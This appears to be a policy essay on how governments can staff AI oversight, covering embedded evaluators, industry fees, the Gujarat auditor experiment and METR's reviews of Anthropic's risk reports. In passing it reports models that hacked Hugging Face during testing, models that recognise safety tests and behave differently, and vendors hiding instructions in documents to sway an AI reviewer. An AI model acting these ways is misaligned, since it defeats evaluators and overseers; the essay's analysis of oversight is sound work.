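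A new law might do little to protect the centre's director from dismissal. The Great American AI Act draft would have the commerce secretary appoint the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Supreme Court also ruled in June 2026 that Congress may not shield the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. Congress could still require the centre to publish its findings and send them to the commerce secretary and to Congress before any decision to restrict a model, so that an unwelcome finding would stay on record even if the director were dismissed for it.

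Advisers may also recommend delay too readily, because people will blame them for clearing a harmful model but seldom for delaying a useful one. A deadline limits that problem but can let a model out before testing is finished. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed a proposed framework that would require the centre to test models before release but let a developer go ahead if the tests were not finished in time. The centre could not block a release in any case, so the requirement would matter only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. A short extension that the centre had to justify in writing would be a reasonable compromise.

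### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The two rival bills in Congress would rely on independent verification organisations for testing.

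The sponsors had published only an outline by November 19 and were still asking experts for comments, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The delay gives the government time to recruit evaluators, but for those 18 months the secretary could halt models without the evaluators, who are best placed to judge which ones to halt.

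The usual precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. They can go anywhere in the plant and see problems that a manager might leave out of a report. The commission moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff. Specialists elsewhere in the commission help the inspectors with questions they cannot answer alone.

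Working on site may be the least important part of the arrangement. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that a regulator mainly needs extensive rights to information, continuous monitoring, and people who come to know one company very well. An evaluator who could read a company's test logs from a government office might learn far more than one who had a desk at the company but no access to the logs.

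In *Send Them In*, Leicht argues for watching AI companies as well as their products, because many of the worst risks may come from decisions about how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to approve. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during testing, so a review that began just before release would have come too late. Similar access to Boeing would have helped the FAA's engineers learn that the company had made MCAS stronger.

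The nuclear comparison is weaker when it comes to what inspectors check. A nuclear plant has a detailed licence, and an inspector can see whether a pump meets the conditions in it. AI companies are subject to few such conditions, so an evaluator would more often have to judge whether something is dangerous without a rule to apply. That judgement takes contributory expertise, or quick access to someone who has it.

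Placing four government evaluators in each of five leading companies would cost about $7 million a year in pay and support, at the Institute for Progress's rates. On a budget of $20 million, CAISSI would have nearly half its staff in those companies and about 25 people left to build tests, examine other models and run the centre.

Evaluators who work daily with a company's engineers may start to see risks as the engineers do, and may hope for a job there at twice the pay. Rotating evaluators helps, but it loses their knowledge of the company. Banning them from joining the company for a year or two afterwards would be a more direct remedy, though it would make recruitment harder. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to let evaluators disclose where they disagree with one another and with company staff.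 The letter concerns private evaluators, but the same rule in government would make it harder for a manager to suppress one evaluator's warning.

Resident inspectors also depend on their agency, because their reports are less useful if the people who receive them are under pressure to approve. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* describes executive orders from 2025 that gave the White House budget office oversight of the commission's rules and required faster licensing. The institute campaigns against those orders, and faster licensing is not necessarily worse.

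### Charging the industry

Regulated companies could pay for the reviewers. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that the FDA uses to hire staff. In return, the agency agrees to targets for review times, which it negotiates with the industry. Reviews became much faster under this arrangement, which Congress renews every five years.

Those targets are the deadlines that Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn linked to later safety problems. If they are right, the risk comes from the deadlines the industry gets in return for its fees, rather than from the fees themselves. Congress could charge AI developers without letting them negotiate the timetable. It should also charge them whether or not the centre approves their systems, so that the centre doesn't have the US Patent Office's incentive to approve.

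AI developers could easily afford such a charge. If five companies shared the $84 million annual cost of an equipped CAISSI equally, each would pay $16.8 million a year. Google spent $16.5 million on lobbying in 2025 and Meta spent $26 million, according to Transformer. But each company would provide a fifth of the centre's income, so a charge fixed in law would be safer than a voluntary contribution, which a company could withdraw after an unwelcome result.

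Fees do not guarantee that staff will keep their jobs. The FDA's cuts in February 2025 included many fee-funded posts. Congress might also cut public funding once the industry is paying fees. The drug-fee law guards against this by letting the FDA collect fees only if public funding stays above a set level.

### Legal duties without the staff to meet them

Congress and presidents have often given agencies new duties on AI without making sure anyone could carry them out. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) searched public sources in late 2022 for evidence that agencies had met 45 requirements in two executive orders and a 2020 law, and could confirm compliance with fewer than 40 percent. About 88 percent of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had not done so, and roughly half or more had not published a list of their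 AI systems.

Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, so the true figures could be better. The study also cannot separate a lack of staff from a lack of interest. Lawrence and colleagues blame missing expertise, too few people, weak leadership and requirements that were often vague about who had to do what. Vague requirements are easier to fix than a shortage of specialists. The paper cites an estimate that less than 2 percent of new machine-learning PhD graduates in 2020 went to work for the government.

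Agencies have since become better at listing their systems. Caputo reports that the 2025 federal inventory contains 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of which agencies classed as high-impact. But listing systems takes much less skill than reviewing them, and GAO's 2026 audit found that agencies were still short of technical experts.

The inventory does give an idea of how many reviewers the government needs. If a specialist spent two weeks on each of the 445 high-impact uses, the work would take about 36,000 hours, or 20 people for a year. Twenty is a small number for the whole government but a large one if every agency has to find its own reviewers. A shared team could review systems for agencies that have only two or three high-impact uses, much as 18F helped agencies with software.

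### AI models as technical advisers

Officials who cannot get a specialist can ask an AI model. Caputo argues that AI could explain technical material in plain terms, identify the assumptions behind a decision and let courts and Congress query long records cheaply. He is writing about how outsiders oversee government agencies, but an official reading a vendor's technical file has the same difficulty.

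An AI model could do a first reading of companies' answers to the EU AI Office far faster than specialists can. It could check each answer against a list of tests the companies should have run, recalculate error rates for each subgroup, and draft questions about anything missing. It could also explain a term as often as an official needed, which a busy colleague might not do. But it could not obtain test results that a company had never sent.

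For AI that agencies use in their own decisions, Caputo proposes three safeguards. Agencies would keep a file on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A significant change to the model would trigger a new legal process. Courts would base their deference to an agency on whether it had audited its AI tools properly, rather than on its expertise. These safeguards would also be useful for an AI that serves as a technical adviser, but an agency with no specialists would need to borrow some to do the audit. Until then, it couldn't know how far to trust the AI in place of specialists.

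The hardest problem is that the AI adviser may come from a company whose products the official is reviewing. Even if the company hasn't rigged it, the adviser may miss weaknesses in systems built on its own model, because both learned from the same data. Suppose it catches 80 percent of flawed systems built on other models but only 50 percent of those built on its own. If 60 of the 100 flawed systems in the running example were built on its own model, it would miss 38 flawed systems, compared with 20 if it caught 80 percent of them all. If it also wrongly stopped 10 percent of the 900 sound systems, 4.5 percent of the approved systems would be flawed, up from 2.4 percent.

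A vendor could also write its documents to influence a model that reads them, for instance by hiding instructions in the text. The adviser's developer can change the model between reviews, so an official's reasons for trusting it in one review might no longer hold in the next.

Using a second model from a competing developer would reduce these risks but not remove them, since developers train their models on much of the same text and two models can make the same mistake. Agreement between them is then weaker evidence than it looks. An agency could find out how much weaker by testing the models on the files with planted flaws that it would use to test its officials, including some about each model's own developer. If a model did worse on files about its own developer, the agency should send such files to a human specialist.

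## Outside auditors and experts on loan from industry

A government that cannot hire enough specialists can try to rely on outside ones. In the simplest arrangement, the developer pays an auditor and the official reads the report, as with company accounts.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more ambitious version called "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must hire a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of overseeing developers, and the government checks whether they achieve the results.

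Governments can also bring in people from AI companies, either by hiring them or through secondment, a temporary loan during which the company still employs them.

In each case the expert may have a reason to please the company under review, as Boeing's representatives did under delegated approval. The best measurement of this incentive's effect comes from Indian factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

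Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its review of them was mostly a formality, even though the system was strict on paper. Auditors worked in teams of four with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the regulator recertified them every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and one that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

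Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 factories that had to file this type of audit in two industrial regions. They chose about half at random and changed the rules for them for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could not shop for a lenient one.
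- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

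Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, most of them narrowly, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. The table gives approximate results for all pollutants.

| Readings | Old system | Reformed system |
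|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

If auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, they passed about 65 percent of violations under the old system and about 14 percent under the reform. The reform made audits much better at detecting violations without training the auditors. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's audits under the two systems, so the auditors had already been able to measure pollution before the reform.

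About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest ones had cleaned up. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The threat was credible because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten in the year before the study.

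Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the result, because pay rose by an average of 21,000 rupees, less than the estimated 26,000 it cost to start taking the measurements. Around 30 percent of factories filed no audit in a given year. Adjusting for differences between factories that filed and those that didn't reduces the estimated fall in false reports from 81 to about 66 percent.

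### What AI audits share with Gujarat and what they lack

AI developers also usually choose their auditors, and they decide what the auditors can see. An auditor who wants another contract, or access to the next model, has a reason to be lenient.

AI audits often lack a measure like a pollution reading, which has an agreed method and a legal limit. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" frontier models is premature, because companies do not make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could confirm or refute. They report scores on tests of a model's behaviour, but training may have taught the model to do well on those tests. In that case, a second auditor who repeated the test would get the same misleading score.

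Gujarat's factories knew when the auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day. A model that recognises a safety test can similarly change its behaviour during the test, and testing it unannounced does not help if the test itself is recognisable. Assigning auditors at random would also be harder, because only a few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, whereas Gujarat had 34 audit firms in the experiment's second year.

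The Gujarat design is much better suited to the ordinary systems that agencies buy. Two auditors can run the same helpline software on the same recorded calls and count the names and dates it gets wrong. Software is in one respect easier to audit than a chimney, whose emissions change from day to day, because the vendor can keep the version fixed. The vendor would then have trouble explaining away a large gap between the two counts.

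### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has the contributory expertise that most officials lack. Its recent work with Anthropic shows how much that expertise can achieve when the developer controls the evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. In support, Anthropic claims that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that it is unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

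METR published its review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the success of the training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods used would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

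The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not test the company's monitoring or examine its training themselves. But that version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official with the same skills and only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

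METR had also needed Anthropic's help to judge what the models could do. Before Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The results looked like a roughly normal advance on earlier models, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported that reading.

Technical skill still helped outside reviewers find errors. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that AI would automate research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

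Access improved in the autumn. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six people and the company cannot veto their conclusions. In November, after seeing extensive private data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that the models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This finding is more specific and more worrying than the October one, but the two reviews covered different risks, so greater access may not fully explain the difference.

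Although METR gained more access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose how far they depended on redacted material, but officials who read them must take much of the reasoning on trust. A regulator with the power to demand documents could read the evidence confidentially, but would still need people skilled enough to interpret it. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained uncertain about it.

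Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to be a check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties would often have to step aside.

METR's published criticisms are evidence that it doesn't just tell Anthropic what the company wants to hear, and its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1 was unpaid. But it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three of its 2026 reviews of the risk reports. As with approval rates, a lenient reviewer would produce that record, but so would a strict one if the risk really was low. Gyges's point about access is the most serious, because a developer could end an evaluator's access after an unwelcome finding.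 A law could prevent that by giving evaluators a right to continued access.

### Licences, compulsory audits and a clearinghouse

The draft Great American AI Act would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license independent organisations to audit frontier models. Transformer reports that developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. An audit would therefore matter only if someone else, such as a customer, a court or the Commerce Department, acted on it.

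The Gujarat case shows the risk of relying on licences. Auditors there were already licensed, but the threat of losing their licences did not keep them honest while factories chose and paid their own auditors. Private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's market would be similarly tempted to be lenient, since developers could switch to a less strict competitor. The scheme therefore depends on a government that can tell when a private regulator is failing and is prepared to close it down.

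The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the state's new law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Yearly audits suit a company's procedures better than its models, because a model could be released and replaced between audits. METR published its evaluations of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 less than three months apart.

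*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) contains the proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry to pay for audits, and assign auditors to developers. Developers would no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly. The Gujarat reform is a reason to add repeat tests by a second evaluator, because an auditor guaranteed a fee could otherwise do very little work.

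The fees would be optional, so developers with something to hide could stay out, whereas Gujarat's regulator imposed the new rules on the factories in its reformed group. Agencies could put some pressure on developers to join by buying only from those that do. The federation also argues that private auditors should do more of the technical work because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. But a federal clearinghouse would decide who may audit whom, and a White House that wanted a favorable result could pressure the clearinghouse instead.

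### Whether an official can judge the auditor

All these schemes face the objection that an official who cannot tell a sound AI system from a flawed one may be just as unable to tell a good auditor from a bad one. Both auditors will submit long, confident reports. If the official can't distinguish them, developers will hire whichever auditor is cheaper or more lenient, and careful auditors will lose business. Gujarat's old system worked much like this, and auditors there sold audits for less than it cost to do them.

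Checking an auditor can take much less expertise than checking a system. In Gujarat, seeing which auditors' readings differed from the colleges' took only subtraction. An agency could also give auditors systems with planted flaws, and an official could read the scores without knowing any machine learning. If a good auditor catches 80 percent of such flaws, a poor one catches 40 percent, and the agency requires each to find at least seven out of ten, the good auditor would pass 88 percent of the time and the poor one about 5 percent.

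The government needs a few specialists of its own, or access to independent ones, to plant the flaws and repeat the tests. On the earlier estimate, reviewing all 445 high-impact uses of AI in the federal government would take 20 people a year, while repeating a random fifth of outside auditors' work would take about four. The agency would then be an intelligent customer for audits, which is easier than being one for every system.

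Track records are of limited use for judging how well auditors prevent rare disasters. An auditor would be poor if 2 percent of its audits missed a flaw that later caused a catastrophe, yet it would still have a 36 percent chance of a spotless record after 50 audits. Track records work better for frequent, visible errors, such as wrong names in call transcripts.

The reply is therefore strong for most of what agencies buy but weak for the risks METR reviewed in October. No one can plant a realistic example of a kind of misalignment that no one knows how to recognise, and two auditors who overlook the same problem will agree with each other. For those risks, an official must judge the auditor's reasoning, which requires at least interactional expertise.

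### Hiring from the companies

People who have worked at an AI company know things that an audit report may leave out, such as which internal tests the engineers take seriously. CAISI and UK AISI have both recruited from leading developers. The worry is that these recruits will favour old colleagues or hope for a job later. Dickinson cites the view that agencies short of expertise have to turn to the industry they regulate for guidance. These arguments are about incentives and don't measure their effect.

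Studies of other agencies have had mixed results. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that the prospect of a private job was associated with tougher enforcement, apparently because lawyers wanted to show their skill. But Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that those patents seemed to be of lower quality.

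One plausible explanation is that the jobs differ in what future employers can see. A lawyer who wins a hard case in public looks valuable even to the firms on the other side, while an examiner who refuses a patent mostly annoys the applicant. AI testers could be in either position. A company that needs people who can find dangerous flaws has good reason to hire the tester who found one in its model, but only if it knows who did the work. Letting government testers publish their findings under their own names would therefore give them a reason to be thorough.

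Borrowing an expert from industry is riskier than hiring one because the expert still has an employer to please. Someone on loan from a developer would not meet Anthropic's standard for its own evaluators, who should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

Independence can matter more than skill. In the running example of 1,000 systems, suppose an expert on loan from industry recognises 80 of the 100 flawed ones but reports only 40, while an independent reviewer recognises 50 and reports them all. If both wrongly stop 10 percent of the sound systems, 6.9 percent of the systems the expert approves are flawed, compared with 5.8 percent of those the independent reviewer approves.

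A government can reduce this conflict of interest by keeping staff on loan from industry away from their own employer's products. But an engineer who reviews a rival's model may gain from delaying it, and would see the rival's secrets. It is safer to have company engineers explain how a system works and have government employees test it and decide whether to approve it. The US government came close to this with GPT-5.6, when OpenAI's experts answered questions in Washington while CAISI ran the tests.
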